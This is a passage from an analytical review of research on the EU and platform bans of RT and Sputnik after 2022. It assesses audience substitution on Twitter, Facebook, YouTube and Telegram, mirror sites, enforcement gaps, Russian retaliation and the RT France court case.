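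The decline came from the most popular of these accounts. Output fell by 24% among frequent posters whose pro-Russia tweets had ranked in the top 5% for engagement, with no clear change among the others. Popular accounts may have relied more on RT for material. They were also the most visible pro-Russia voices left on the platform and had the most reason to worry about further bans.

The evidence that other users did not gain a bigger audience after the ban is much weaker than the evidence that they did not produce more pro-Russia tweets. Engagement with the popular frequent posters' pro-Russia tweets rose by an estimated 22%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 19% to a rise of about 83%. Caesmann and colleagues correctly report no statistically significant change, but a large shift of attention towards these accounts would also fit the data.

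TASS, Russia's state news agency, did not obviously replace RT and Sputnik either. Compared with those two outlets, which kept tweeting to the rest of the world, its pro-Russia output fell by about 27% and its engagement rose by about 21%, but neither change was distinguishable from zero. TASS mostly publishes short news items, so it was a poor substitute for RT.

### Did the outlets set the agenda?

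Caesmann and colleagues explain the fall in tweets that did not cite RT or Sputnik by arguing that the outlets were agenda-setters, meaning that they influenced which subjects other people raised. They suggest that the outlets gave sympathisers ready-made stories, pictures and arguments to reuse, and showed which arguments had the Kremlin's approval. Without the outlets, a person who wanted to defend Russia would have had to find arguments alone and guess whether they matched the official line.

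To test this, the researchers identified the five topics that appeared most often in the outlets' own tweets each day and calculated what share of each user's tweets that day touched on any of them. Among EU users, this share was 8.1% before the ban. It then fell by 1.4 percentage points, or 17%, compared with users outside the EU. The number of topics per tweet did not change, so EU users were discussing as many topics as before but turning less often to those RT and Sputnik were pushing.

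The result is consistent with the explanation, but it could also have other causes. On most days the outlets' top topics were broad, such as "sanctions", "media bias", "donbass" or "diplomacy", and people could have picked them up from any newspaper. If the news in Germany and France turned to refugees while British news stayed on sanctions, the overlap with RT would fall in the EU even if nobody there had ever got their topics from RT.

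The results for different kinds of tweets also fit the theory poorly. The overlap fell by 11% within pro-Russia tweets (p = 0.068), compared with 17% across all tweets, even though people posting pro-Russia tweets should have depended on the outlets most and so changed topics most. Caesmann and colleagues point out that the 17% partly reflects fewer pro-Russia tweets after the ban. The 11% is therefore a fairer measure of whether people who kept defending Russia moved away from RT's topics, and the evidence for it is suggestive at best.

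The researchers also matched tweets to 26 false stories about the war that EUvsDisinfo, the EU's project for tracking disinformation, recorded in February and March 2022. All ten measures of how far those stories spread fell in the EU after the ban, which supports their earlier finding. Repeating a particular false story is better evidence that someone borrowed from RT or Sputnik than discussing a topic like sanctions, though people could also have found these stories through other pro-Russia sources.

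The study ends two weeks after the ban because the UK banned the outlets on 18 March, which would have removed most of the comparison group. Twitter closed free access for academic researchers in February 2023, so the team could not extend the data later. Two weeks is long enough to see people lose a source but may be too short for them to settle on another. The sample includes only tweets with the chosen keywords and excludes retweets of posts longer than 140 characters. If a user stopped tweeting about Ukraine and started sharing the same arguments on Telegram, the change would appear in the data as a success for the ban.

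### Friction in Facebook's fringe groups

In *Blocking the information war?*, Santos Okholm, Ebrahimi Fard and ten Thij (2024) studied a more committed audience, 492 public Facebook groups that had regularly shared links to far-right, anti-vaccine or conspiracy websites during 2021. They counted the links posted in these groups in the three months before and the three months after 2 March 2022.

The groups came from nine EU countries: Austria, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. There is no comparison group outside the EU to show what would have happened without the ban.

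Santos Okholm and colleagues expected the ban to work through "friction", a term from censorship research for anything that makes information harder but not impossible to reach. A determined reader could still use a VPN or look for RT elsewhere, but each extra step puts some people off. Facebook sometimes added only mild friction, showing a notice that the content was banned in Europe but still letting people post the links.

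The researchers tracked 45 web addresses belonging to RT and Sputnik and 84 of the outlets' social media accounts. Sharing dropped sharply after the ban, and from then on only occasional links appeared. The researchers chart daily counts but do not give a percentage. The drop was clearest for RT in the French and German groups. In the Italian groups it was clearest for Sputnik, because RT had no Italian edition.

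Sharing of other pro-Russia websites hardly changed, so the groups did not simply replace RT with the most similar sites. The researchers followed 185 addresses. A few sites, such as Donbass Insider and Global Research, gained some shares but remained marginal.

Without a comparison group, the whole drop cannot be attributed to the ban. Within days of the ban, Meta began demoting links to Russian state media and showing users a prompt before they shared them, which would also have reduced sharing. Still, links to an outlet were likely to disappear from a group once most of its members could no longer open the outlet's pages and website, with or without a demotion.

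The findings on Telegram are less encouraging for the ban. Telegram was by far the most common alternative platform in the groups' links. Among the 50 Telegram channels the groups shared most, the number that Santos Okholm and colleagues classified as pro-Russia rose from 7 before the ban to 14 after it. They counted a channel as pro-Russia if, between 2 and 20 March, it posted at least one of a set of debunked claims about the war, such as that Ukraine was a Nazi regime.

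The ban may not have caused the doubling. A full-scale war had begun six days earlier, and channels about the war would probably have become more popular anyway. The pro-Russia channels were also still a minority.

The article is inconsistent about whether the groups shared more links to alternative platforms after the ban. According to the abstract, the ban increased this sharing, but the analysis finds that it was high throughout and did not rise. The analysis is more reliable because it describes the data directly. If the analysis is right, the groups linked to Telegram about as much as before, but more of the popular channels were pro-Russia.

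### Ordinary users and committed audiences

Both studies find that people mostly stopped sharing RT and Sputnik where the platform blocked them. They also find that the most obvious substitutes did not replace them there, whether frequent posters on Twitter or other pro-Russia websites on Facebook. This agreement is useful because the studies have different weaknesses. Caesmann and colleagues had an outside comparison but only two weeks of data after the ban, while Santos Okholm and colleagues had three months of data but nothing to compare the groups with.

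The two studies measure different things, however. The Facebook study counts links, which show where people got their material, so it would miss a group member who repeated RT's arguments in their own words without linking to a source. The Twitter study counts pro-Russia arguments wherever they came from, so it can help show whether the ban reduced pro-Russia opinion on the platform as well as the visibility of RT and Sputnik. Only the Twitter study supports the claim that cutting the supply from the two outlets also reduced the pro-Russia content that other people produced.

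The results for committed audiences look harder to reconcile, but they do not necessarily conflict. On Twitter, the heaviest posters of pro-Russia tweets posted fewer of them, though on as many days as before. In the Facebook groups, pro-Russia Telegram channels became more prominent, but a group can share more of these channels without its members writing more pro-Russia posts of their own.

The frequent posters on Twitter had already been defending Russia, often several times a day, while the Facebook groups had formed around other causes, such as opposition to vaccines. Many of the groups already used Telegram because other platforms had removed that kind of material. They could reach a pro-Russia channel there in one click, so the ban was a small obstacle for them. It was a bigger obstacle for Twitter users who had relied on RT's account and did not use Telegram.

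## Where audiences and outlets went after removal

After a platform removes an outlet, the outlet's followers may turn to similar channels on the same platform. The outlet may move to another platform or set up its website at a new address, and its government may rely more on fake accounts and websites that hide who runs them. These are all forms of substitution, the movement of audiences or producers from a restricted source to similar unrestricted ones.

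### YouTube's worldwide block

YouTube's block of March 2022 applied in every country, so viewers could not get around it by disguising their location. In *Information control on YouTube during Russia's invasion of Ukraine*, Golovchenko, Pedersen and colleagues (2025) studied 40 Russian-language channels in the 40 days before and after 12 March 2022, the day after YouTube announced the block. They collected 12.3 million comments on 13,950 videos.

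YouTube had blocked ten of these channels, including RT's Russian service, the state channels Rossiya 1 and Rossiya 24, and the defence ministry's Zvezda. Golovchenko and colleagues' *Channels appendix* lists another ten that supported the Kremlin but stayed online, including a television station in Krasnodar, the blogger Anatoly Shariy and the writer Nikolai Starikov. For comparison, the researchers added ten channels critical of the Russian government and ten popular entertainment channels.

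The study counted comments because YouTube shows outsiders only a video's current view count, whereas every comment has a timestamp. Comments on the blocked channels were still available through YouTube's data interface that spring, although the videos no longer played.

| Pro-Kremlin channels | Earlier period | Comments a day, earlier | Comments a day, 12–22 March | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
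| Blocked | Ten days before the block | 12,517 | 23 | −99.8% |
| Not blocked | 31 January – 10 February | 1,199 | 2,513 | +110% |

Golovchenko and colleagues attribute the drop on the blocked channels to the block. The drop was sudden and almost total, and the other groups of channels showed no similar change. It began within hours of YouTube's announcement, according to the Crown Princess Mary Center's *CPH Tech Policy Brief #1*, a 2022 summary of the team's early results. The researchers could only collect comments that still existed when they gathered the data, so deletions may account for a little of the fall in the first days.

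The ultra-conservative channel Tsargrad does not really belong among the ten blocked channels, because YouTube had restricted it in July 2020, long before the invasion. Golovchenko and colleagues list it in their article among the channels whose comments fell, but their appendix on comments after the ban shows no reduction for it. The ten channels had hardly any comments after 12 March, so Tsargrad's count must have been small already.

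### How much of the activity moved

The daily figures are probably averages per channel rather than totals for ten channels, though neither the article nor its appendices specifies which. The article reports a peak of 250,000 comments a day at the start of the invasion, followed by a slight drop. If that peak refers to the blocked channels, a total of 12,517 a week or two later would be a 95% fall, which is too large to call slight. An average of 12,517 would make the total about 125,000.

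The answer doesn't affect a rough estimate of how much activity moved, because both groups contain ten channels. Dividing the gain on the unblocked channels by the loss on the blocked ones gives

(2,513 − 1,199) / (12,517 − 23) = 1,314 / 12,494 ≈ 10.5%

However, the two starting figures come from different periods. The blocked channels' figure is from early March, when the war had already increased commenting. The unblocked channels' figure is from before the invasion, so the war probably caused some of their later gain. If their comments had already risen to 1,800 a day by early March, the gain after the block would be 713 a day, or 5.7% of the loss.

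For these ten channels, 10.5% is more likely to be too high than too low. But viewers could also have gone to pro-Kremlin channels outside the sample, so the share that moved within YouTube as a whole could be larger.

Even with this movement, pro-Kremlin channels lost far more comments than they gained. Across the two groups, daily comments fell 82%, from 13,716 to 2,536. Golovchenko and colleagues did not estimate a net effect, but they thought the block had probably disrupted the pro-Kremlin part of YouTube despite the substitution.

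They also followed the people who had commented on the blocked channels before 12 March. Their comments on the unblocked pro-Kremlin channels more than doubled, while their comments on channels critical of the government rose only slightly. The increase therefore did not come only from newcomers drawn to YouTube by the war. People selected for being active in one period tend to be less active in the next, which makes the increase more telling. Comments on both kinds of channel fell again two or three weeks after the block, probably because the channels in the sample uploaded fewer videos.

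Golovchenko and colleagues do not claim that the block caused this movement. The block is the only plausible reason that nine large channels went silent overnight, but people might comment more on a political channel in the third week of a war for many reasons. For example, Russia blocked Instagram on the night of 13 to 14 March, which could have sent some Instagram users to YouTube. That would probably have raised comments on all kinds of channels, though, and comments jumped at that moment only on the unblocked pro-Kremlin ones. Comments on government-critical channels had begun to rise some days earlier. I think blocking the nine channels probably caused some of the movement, but how much is unclear.

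### Searching and being recommended

Some viewers may have searched for a replacement, but YouTube's recommendations could also have led people to other channels when they were not looking for one. Suppose a regular viewer of Rossiya 24 has four of its videos at the top of their recommendations and one of Shariy's in fifth place. When YouTube removes Rossiya 24, Shariy's video moves to the top with the same score as before, because the removal does not change what the system has learned about the viewer's tastes.

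YouTube has indicated that engagement affects a video's visibility, for instance in search results. If former Rossiya 24 viewers comment on Shariy's videos, more people may therefore see those videos, including some who never watched state television.

Golovchenko and colleagues could not tell these routes apart because comments do not show how a person found a video. YouTube records whether a view began with a search, a recommendation or a link from another site, so it could distinguish them.

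The independent Russian news outlet Meduza (2024) reported in June that YouTube was still recommending videos that praised the war, from channels with hundreds of thousands of subscribers. By then, YouTube had removed more than 10,000 channels spreading Russian propaganda, according to estimates.

### Why Twitter looked different

On Twitter, frequent pro-Russia posters wrote less after the EU ban, and other accounts showed no clear gain in engagement.

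One possible reason the YouTube and Twitter findings differ is that the studies measured different things. YouTube comments respond to other people's videos, while the Twitter study mainly counted people's own posts. Someone can watch and comment on a new channel without posting more of their own material. The Twitter measure closest to YouTube comments is engagement with the most popular frequent posters, but that estimate was so imprecise that a shift nearly as large as the one on YouTube could have gone undetected.

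Language probably matters too. A Russian speaker who lost Rossiya 24 could choose among many other pro-Kremlin channels, some with large audiences. The Twitter users lived in western Europe, where fewer outlets offered RT's view of the war in German, French or Italian. The Facebook study of fringe groups fits this explanation, since the groups' members also wrote mostly in western European languages and hardly turned to other pro-Russia websites.

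The platforms also treated possible substitutes differently. Twitter already excluded labelled state media accounts from its recommendations, so it was unlikely to show TASS to people who had lost RT. But this filter didn't cover ordinary pro-Russia users, so it can't explain why they didn't gain from RT's removal.

Where people lived may explain more of the difference between the YouTube and Twitter findings than how the studies chose them. Many of the YouTube commenters were probably in Russia, where supporting the war in public carried no risk, while some people in the EU may have kept quiet for fear of being banned next. The YouTube study followed people who had commented on banned channels, and they could be more determined than the average Twitter user. But Twitter users with links to RT or Sputnik cut their pro-Russia output at least as much as the others did.

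The differences in language and measurement seem to me the most convincing reasons, but no study has varied one while keeping the other fixed. Counting comments on German-language YouTube channels, for example, would help separate them.

### Website visits and new addresses

Removing an outlet from social media does not close its website, so the EU ban also requires internet providers to block access. Balint, Wildon and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness of the sanctions on Russian state-affiliated media in the European Union*, examined how well the blocking worked. They wrote it for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation. They identified 69 news sites belonging to RT or Rossiya Segodnya and compared estimated visits before and after the invasion.

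| Visits per month | July–September 2021 | April–June 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | 326 million | 266 million | −18% |
| From the EU | 54 million | 14 million (June only) | −74% |
| From elsewhere (calculated) | 272 million | 252 million | −7% |

The EU accounted for about two thirds of the worldwide loss in visits, although only a sixth of visits had previously come from there. This fits a loss caused by the ban, because the war itself affected interest in Russian news everywhere.

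The size of the EU decline is less certain. The visit figures are estimates by SimilarWeb, a web analytics company, which gave only the five countries with the largest audiences for each site, so a country that drops from fifth place to sixth disappears from the data. Balint and colleagues report falls of 100% in six countries, among them Belgium, Ireland and Sweden, and take this to mean that nobody there visited the sites. More likely, these countries dropped out of the top five. Estonia's rise of 953% could be partly due to its entering the top five.

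RT responded to the blocks by opening copies of its sites at new web addresses. Balint and colleagues found 19 that people in the EU could open: nine in German, seven in Spanish, two in French and one in English. Twelve were created after the ban was announced. The researchers linked each site to RT through at least two shared technical details, such as the servers it used.

In June 2022 the 19 sites received 3.8 million visits, of which 3.3 million came from the EU. Since the EU total of 14 million already includes these, visits from the EU to all the other sites were down to 10.7 million. The new addresses had thus won back

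3.3 / (54 − 10.7) ≈ 8%

of the lost visits within about four months. That is small as a share of the loss, but it made up almost a quarter of the visits that remained.

Worldwide, visits to the sites from search engines fell by 100% and visits from links on social media by 70%, but visits by people who typed or pasted the address fell by only 40%. The ban and the platforms' own measures reduced visits more among people who came across RT than among people who already wanted to read it. Visits from Facebook fell from 9.7 million in the 2021 data to none in June 2022, and visits from Twitter fell from 7.0 million to 2.5 million.

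Twitter's geoblock also had a gap. Balint and colleagues found that the country users declared in their settings could override the technical signals Twitter used to locate them. Twitter closed the gap later that year.

### RT in Spanish

The EU ban covers RT's Spanish service but applies only within the EU. Most Spanish speakers live in the Americas, so RT could keep publishing to most of its Spanish-speaking audience. Meta's worldwide demotion applied in the Americas, but Twitter and Facebook left its accounts open there.

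RT's main Spanish Twitter account promoted the new addresses most actively. It shared links to them more than 9,000 times between February and June 2022, moving from one address to the next every few weeks. On 1 April, 36 tweets from two of RT's Spanish accounts received 2,637 retweets. Over the five months, nearly 50,000 Twitter users shared links to the copied sites more than 450,000 times. Apart from RT, the users who shared them most seemed to be Spanish speakers in Latin America.

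The EU ban did not affect these users, so they did not need a new address to get around it. But outlets also used new addresses to escape labels and demotions, as Nimmo and Gleicher reported for Facebook, and doing so could help RT outside the EU too.

EU readers used the Spanish copies as well. Where SimilarWeb gave a breakdown by country, an average of 66% of the visits came from Spain. A Spanish copy was the most popular of the 19 sites, with almost 2.7 million visits in three months.

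### Telegram

On Telegram, an outlet can run a channel that sends posts to every subscriber in the order it publishes them. An outlet that moves there no longer depends on an engagement-ranked feed to reach its subscribers, but it loses the recommendations that might bring in new people.

*Partial Mobilization* (Hanley and Durumeric, 2024) measured how much Russian outlets turned to Telegram. It used 215,000 articles from 16 Russian news and propaganda sites and 2.48 million messages from the 732 public Telegram channels those sites linked to, all from January to September 2022.

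After the invasion, the channels' output rose from about 6,500 messages a day to more than 27,000, and it was still around 11,000 in September. Telegram's share of the sites' links to other websites rose from 4.0% to a peak of about 10.5%, then stayed above 6%. Links to Twitter declined slightly. RT and Sputnik also published pages explaining how to install Telegram.

The rise in links is better evidence of a deliberate move than the rise in messages, because war produces more news and many of these channels posted constant updates on the fighting. Hanley and Durumeric also chose the channels using links from all of 2022, so their sample includes channels that became important only because of the war. Channels chosen in January would probably have grown less.

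Neither figure measures an audience. About 81% of the Telegram messages were in Russian and only 6% in English, so the study is mainly evidence that outlets with Russian-speaking readers moved to Telegram. Many of those readers had also just lost access to Facebook and Twitter because Russia had blocked both sites. The study is much weaker evidence that Germans or Spaniards followed RT to Telegram.

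Balint and colleagues' web traffic data suggest the same. In June 2022, Telegram sent only about 24,000 visits to the 69 Russian sites, less than 1% of what Twitter sent. Such data often record clicks from messaging apps as typed addresses, so the true number is probably higher. People may also read the posts on Telegram without visiting the sites.

Telegram also did more than replace the outlets' old accounts, because topics moved between it and the news sites in both directions. Hanley and Durumeric excluded the outlets' official channels and used a language model to match passages with the same meaning. About a third of the topics on Telegram had appeared first on one of the news sites, and 14% of the topics on the news sites had appeared first on Telegram. Platforms that blocked RT's accounts could not interrupt this exchange.

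### Copies without RT's name

Material can also reach readers with no visible sign of its source. In April 2022, *Banning RT and Sputnik across Europe* (Bundtzen and Dorn, 2022) described a German-language site that had published a Sputnik article word for word a day after the original. Bundtzen and Dorn could not tell whether such sites shared Russia's views or just wanted visitors for their advertisements.

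Balint and colleagues searched for more of these copies by entering into Google the headlines of 66 RT articles in English, German, French and Spanish that portrayed Ukrainian refugees negatively. They found 112 sites that had copied RT articles in full, compared with 12 sites they could tie to RT and five exact replicas of unknown origin. The number indicates how easily the text spread, but they did not measure how many people read the 112 sites.

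By 2026, a network of news sites called Pravda was doing this in several languages. It publishes almost nothing of its own. In August 2026, InternetUA reported on an analysis of more than 7,000 articles from the network's Ukrainian, Moldovan, Georgian and Estonian editions by Iryna Subota, a specialist in countering disinformation, and colleagues from Georgia and Moldova. Depending on the edition, 97% to 100% of the articles came from Telegram. The network translates the posts, and local far-right, pro-Russian or conspiracy sites then pick up the translations. The Estonian edition contained material from RT and Sputnik, both under EU sanctions.

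The ban on taking part in evasion could apply to such a site, but someone first has to trace the text back to its source. A platform that checks only the account's name or the web address will miss the connection.

### Covert operations

Meta reported in February 2023 that open activity by Russian state media on its platforms had declined over the previous year, while covert Russian activity about the war had "sharply increased". Covert activity here means coordinated networks of fake accounts that hide who runs them. In the report, Nimmo and Gleicher described the new operations as high in volume and very low in quality.

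The timing alone does not establish that Russia replaced the outlets it had lost with fake accounts. A government at war has reasons to expand both its state media and its use of fake accounts. Meta can also count only the operations it finds, and it was presumably looking harder for Russian ones in 2022 than in 2021. The two largest operations came from private groups, not from RT or Sputnik. Some of these groups were connected to Yevgeny Prigozhin, the founder of the Wagner mercenary group. Nimmo and Gleicher point out that such groups have an interest in exaggerating their effectiveness to clients.

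A stronger link between state media and covert operations emerged in September 2024, when Meta banned RT and other state outlets worldwide. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Meta accused Russian state media networks themselves of running deceptive influence operations. If Meta is right, the same organisations were working both openly and covertly. That would not show that the 2022 restrictions caused the covert work, which could have gone on without them.

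Labels and demotions are of little use against covert accounts, because a platform has to know which accounts a state controls before it can apply them. But covert accounts are also less useful to the state in some ways, since they start without RT's name or its millions of followers, and they lose any audience they have built once a platform finds them.

### Gaps in enforcement

For years it was unclear what the EU ban covered. Bundtzen and Dorn cite the lawyer Björnstjern Baade of the Free University of Berlin, who argued that EU law defines broadcasting as a scheduled service like television or radio. On that reading, the ban would not cover a written article or a clip posted by a private user. The European Commission interpreted the ban much more broadly, and in July 2026 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that it applies to any openly accessible website.

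Subota tested the official RT sites in France and Belgium and found that one internet provider blocked them while another did not. In Germany, the investigative newsroom Correctiv found more than 20 copies of RT's German site in February 2026. According to InternetUA, the country's largest internet providers did not block the copies, and an ordinary web search led to them. ISD had counted nine German copies in 2022. The problem had clearly persisted, but the two searches used different methods, so the higher count doesn't prove that it had grown.

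InternetUA also includes RT's new account on X in the German case. The account received 6 million views in five days in June 2026, which is good evidence that RT could reopen on a large platform four years after the ban. The figure is poor evidence of the size of RT's German audience, because it may include many views by the same people and does not separate viewers in Germany from viewers elsewhere.

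Telegram began blocking RT and Sputnik for users with EU phone numbers in early 2022, but the channels of other Russian state media stayed open until the end of 2024. RIA Novosti, Rossiya 1 and others then became unavailable to users in the EU, and Russia promised to retaliate, according to Fortune's *Kremlin threatens retaliation* (2024). Science Feedback's *Telegram takes unprecedented step in blocking Russian media channels* reports that Telegram acted two weeks after the fact-checking group and its partner Alliance4Europe published evidence of sanctioned outlets using the platform, and that the block was incomplete. When Subota checked 27 sanctioned outlets in 2025, Telegram had blocked at least one channel for only 16 of them. Because a single outlet can have dozens of channels, even those 16 may still have had others open.

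Nazari reported in *European Union* that people could still reach material from sanctioned outlets on Facebook and Meta's other services. This was the fourth report in a series, after similar ones on YouTube, TikTok and X.

These gaps affect a fairly small part of the outlets' total audience. Even for sites in Russian, only about 3% to 5% of visits come from the EU, according to *La non mise en oeuvre des sanctions*, a French-language study of how the sanctions work in practice. Germany, with its large Russian-speaking population, has the biggest audience in the EU.

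### The French orders of 2025 and 2026

France has gone furthest in forcing companies to act. A law of May 2024 gave its media regulator, Arcom, new powers to enforce the EU sanctions online, but Arcom was slow to use them. The Comité Diderot, a campaign group, sent Arcom many reports of evasion, and the National Assembly asked it to make better use of the law. In March 2025 Arcom issued a formal order to the satellite operator Eutelsat, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

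Arcom turned to the web in February 2026, when it ordered internet providers and the services that translate web addresses into the numbers computers use to block 35 Russian media sites, Duchêne reported. Search engines had to remove the sites from their results, along with the pages of four streaming platforms that carried sanctioned Russian channels. Involving several kinds of company makes sense given ISD's findings, because a block by one provider doesn't affect another's customers, and a search engine can lead people to copies that no provider has blocked yet.

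Arcom's order to Meta, Telegram and X followed on 30 November 2026. It covers individuals under EU sanctions as well as media outlets, according to Satellifacts' *Arcom : mise en demeure de Meta, Telegram et X* (2026). Le Monde reported that Arcom also stopped the broadcast of six Russian television channels. France was in the middle of a presidential campaign, and Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot welcomed the decision when an interviewer asked about foreign interference in the election.

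A company notified on 30 November had until 3 December to comply. The order requires platforms to block only the accounts and material that Arcom specified, and only for users in France. If RT or Sputnik opens another account on X, Arcom will have to find it and add it to the list.

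## Side effects on trust, press freedom and equal treatment

The European Federation of Journalists objected to the EU ban before it took effect. On 1 March 2022 it called the ban an "act of censorship" that could backfire among people who followed RT and Sputnik, as Caesmann and colleagues recount. Three days later the International Press Institute said that Russia might respond by banning Western media, according to *Stemming the Narrative Flow* (Hoyle and Pijpers, 2022). There is still little evidence on whether the ban damaged trust in the EU, but much more on how Russia retaliated.

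### Trust in the EU's commitment to free speech

In July 2025, Caesmann and colleagues surveyed 900 people from the online panel Prolific, 300 each in Germany, France and Italy. Everyone read short texts about the EU's humanitarian and financial aid to Ukraine. A randomly chosen half also read about the ban on RT and Sputnik. Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how well the EU protects free speech and media independence.

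| Rating | Change after reading about the ban | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Free speech | −0.163 points | 0.040 |
| Media independence | −0.075 points | 0.452 |
| Average of the two | −0.120 points | 0.095 |

The researchers had named the average as their main outcome in advance. It fell by about 0.09 standard deviations, which is significant only at the 10% level. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the standard error, runs from −0.26 to 0.02 points, so the data are consistent with both no effect and an effect twice as large as the estimate.

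Caesmann and colleagues designed the survey to detect effects of at least 0.2 standard deviations. If the true effect were 0.09, only about four in ten surveys like this one would detect it at the usual 5% level. Taken by itself, the effect on the free speech question was significant at that level, but so was the effect on an unrelated question about support for refugees, which the researchers attributed to chance. The comparison group read two texts instead of three, so the survey can't fully separate the effect of the ban from the effect of reading one more text about EU policy.

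The drop was concentrated among the 182 participants who called themselves centrists. The researchers had not planned this analysis. The sample included 429 people on the left but only 87 on the right, too few to say much about right-wing opinion. Trust in national governments, the EU and the Commission barely changed.

Even a real drop in the rating would be hard to interpret, because someone who learns that the EU has shut out two broadcasters has learned something true about its record on free speech, and a lower rating may reflect that. The survey is weak evidence of a small negative effect. It also took place three years after the ban, when some participants already knew about it, and it did not ask about demotion or labels.

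### Russia's measures against Western media

Russia gave a reason for most of its measures, which helps in judging whether the Western restrictions caused them.

| Date | Russian measure | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February 2022 | Closes the Moscow bureau of Deutsche Welle (DW), Germany's public international broadcaster | Germany's ban on RT's German channel |
| 25 February 2022 | Announces limits on Facebook | Facebook's treatment of four state outlets |
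| 1 March 2022 | Takes the independent Russian stations Ekho Moskvy and TV Rain off the air | Their coverage of the war |
| 4 March 2022 | Blocks Facebook | Discrimination against Russian media |
| 4 March 2022 | Blocks the websites of the BBC and DW | False information about the war |
| 18 May 2022 | Closes the Moscow bureau of CBC, Canada's public broadcaster | Canada's ban on RT |
| 25 June 2024 | Blocks 81 European outlets | The EU's ban on four more Russian outlets |

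The two bureau closures and the 2024 blocks are the clearest cases of retaliation. Each quickly followed a foreign restriction and targeted media from the country or countries that had imposed it. In 2024 the Russian foreign ministry said it would reconsider the blocks if the EU lifted its ban. Without the Western bans, these three measures would probably not have come when they did.

DW lost its bureau three weeks before the invasion, after German regulators had banned RT's German channel for broadcasting without a licence. A Berlin court upheld the ban on 30 June 2026 because RT DE counted as a broadcaster in its own right and therefore needed a licence (Beetz, Lipinski and Maurer 2026, *Verbieten, sanktionieren, bestrafen*). Enforcing ordinary licensing rules had been enough to provoke Russia, so a milder measure than the EU ban might not have spared Western correspondents.

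The treatment of RT probably had much less to do with Russia's blocks of early March 2022. Russia also silenced Ekho Moskvy and TV Rain, two Russian stations that had played no part in any measure against state media. On 4 March it introduced prison terms of up to 15 years for spreading "false information" about the army. A government trying to suppress independent reporting on the war would have had reason to block the BBC even if RT had not been restricted.

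Clegg said on 25 February that Russia had ordered Meta to stop fact-checking and labelling posts by four state outlets, and that Meta had refused. Russia's first limits on Facebook were therefore partly a response to labels, and they came days before the EU ban or the worldwide demotion. But Facebook also carried uncensored news about the war, so Russia would probably have blocked it eventually, whatever Meta did with RT.

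The Kremlin also threatened further limits on Western media after the EU's General Court upheld the ban on RT in July 2022, according to Arab News' *Russian anger after EU court upholds ban on RT* (2022). This threat is weaker evidence of retaliation than a measure aimed at a particular country's media, because the Kremlin was already restricting Western outlets for their war coverage.

### Who chose the outlets

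The Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the member states, decided which outlets to ban. According to Kukava (2022), in *Temporary Prohibition of Broadcasting of RT France in the EU*, it first banned them until 31 July 2022 and then extended the ban until 31 January 2023. It has kept extending the ban since. The ministers' grounds were that Russia's leadership controlled the outlets and that the outlets were "essential and instrumental" in supporting the invasion.

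State control alone would therefore not have justified the ban. But the grounds are specific to Russia and set no general rule for warring states, so the EU would need a new political decision to treat another country's outlets the same way.

Platforms' own staff chose the outlets. Twitter's 2020 policy covered five countries, but the company at first labelled outlets from only two, Russia and China. It later added others, including Iran's Press TV. Bradshaw and colleagues compared platforms' labels for five international channels with published research on government interference in the channels' work.

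| Channel | Documented interference | Platforms with a label |
|---|---|---|
| RT (Russia) | Yes | YouTube, Facebook, Twitter |
| CGTN (China) | Yes | YouTube, Facebook, Twitter |
| TRT World (Turkey) | Yes | YouTube |
| Al Jazeera English (Qatar) | None found | YouTube |
| Voice of America (US) | None found | YouTube |

YouTube treated all five outlets alike because it considered only their funding. Al Jazeera and Voice of America complained that this put independent journalism in the same category as propaganda. NPR and the BBC made the same complaint about Twitter in 2023.

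The best evidence of unequal treatment is TRT World, which neither Facebook nor Twitter labelled even though researchers had documented Turkish government interference in the channel. Twitter's policy covered only five countries, which the company had chosen itself, and Turkey was not one of them. Facebook's policy had no such limit. Readers therefore could not safely assume that an outlet without a label was independent, though this does not show that the labels on RT were wrong.

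### Labels on individual journalists

Nearly half of the active accounts that researchers found with Twitter's Russian label belonged to individual journalists. On RT's account, the label identifies who runs it, but on a reporter's personal account it identifies an employer and appears even on posts about the reporter's family or favourite football team.

When Twitter labelled a journalist's account, it also stopped recommending anything the journalist posted, without having to show that any of it was false or that an editor had ordered it. Twitter had good reason to apply the policy to some staff, since an editor-in-chief can easily publish the outlet's material from a personal account, but that reason is weaker for a junior reporter or an occasional contributor.

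Twitter could have labelled these journalists and kept recommending them. Readers would still have known about their connection to state media, and the journalists would not have lost the chance to reach new readers because of where they worked. Without a public list of labelled accounts, outsiders could not check whether Twitter treated similar people alike.

### Outlets of other states at war

Twitter's April 2022 rule on government accounts could have covered other states at war, not only Russia. But the company dropped the filters about six months before the war in Gaza began, so that war can't show whether Twitter would have applied the rule evenly.

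During the India-Pakistan conflict in spring 2025, the Indian government ordered platforms to block Pakistani media. YouTube blocked channels in India including Dawn News and Geo News, although both are privately owned. On 8 May X said it had received orders to block more than 8,000 accounts in India. X complied but objected that in most cases India had not said which posts broke the law. Days later X withheld the accounts of two Chinese state outlets, the Global Times and Xinhua, and of TRT World.

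These were geoblocks, partly because India's orders had force only in India. YouTube had chosen to block the Russian channels worldwide, but it did not do the same with either side's channels in this case.

Israel has used an April 2024 law to shut down Al Jazeera's operations. The Qatari government funds Al Jazeera, but Qatar was not at war with Israel. Caesmann and colleagues cite this and the EU ban as examples of democracies restricting foreign media.

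Neither case is evidence that a government copied the EU, but both show why the test for restricting an outlet matters. The Council at least had to claim that an outlet was under state control and supported an invasion, while India's orders also covered private news channels.

### *RT France v Council*

RT's French service challenged the ban on 8 March 2022. The General Court's president refused to suspend it on 30 March, and the full case failed on 27 July, Inforrm (2022) reports. It was the first case that the court's Grand Chamber, which hears the most important cases, had decided under a fast-track procedure, according to the CJEU's *The Grand Chamber of the General Court dismisses RT France’s application* (2022). (The CJEU is the Court of Justice of the European Union, and the General Court is part of it.)

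The General Court of the EU's *Judgment of the General Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022) covers five main questions.

RT France argued that only French authorities could regulate its content, because EU countries normally regulate their own media. The judges held that the Council could act under its foreign policy and sanctions powers. They gave it "broad discretion" over what the restrictions should contain, according to Verfassungsblog (2026).

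**The right to be heard.** The Council banned RT France without hearing it first. The judges accepted this because the war had made the matter so urgent.

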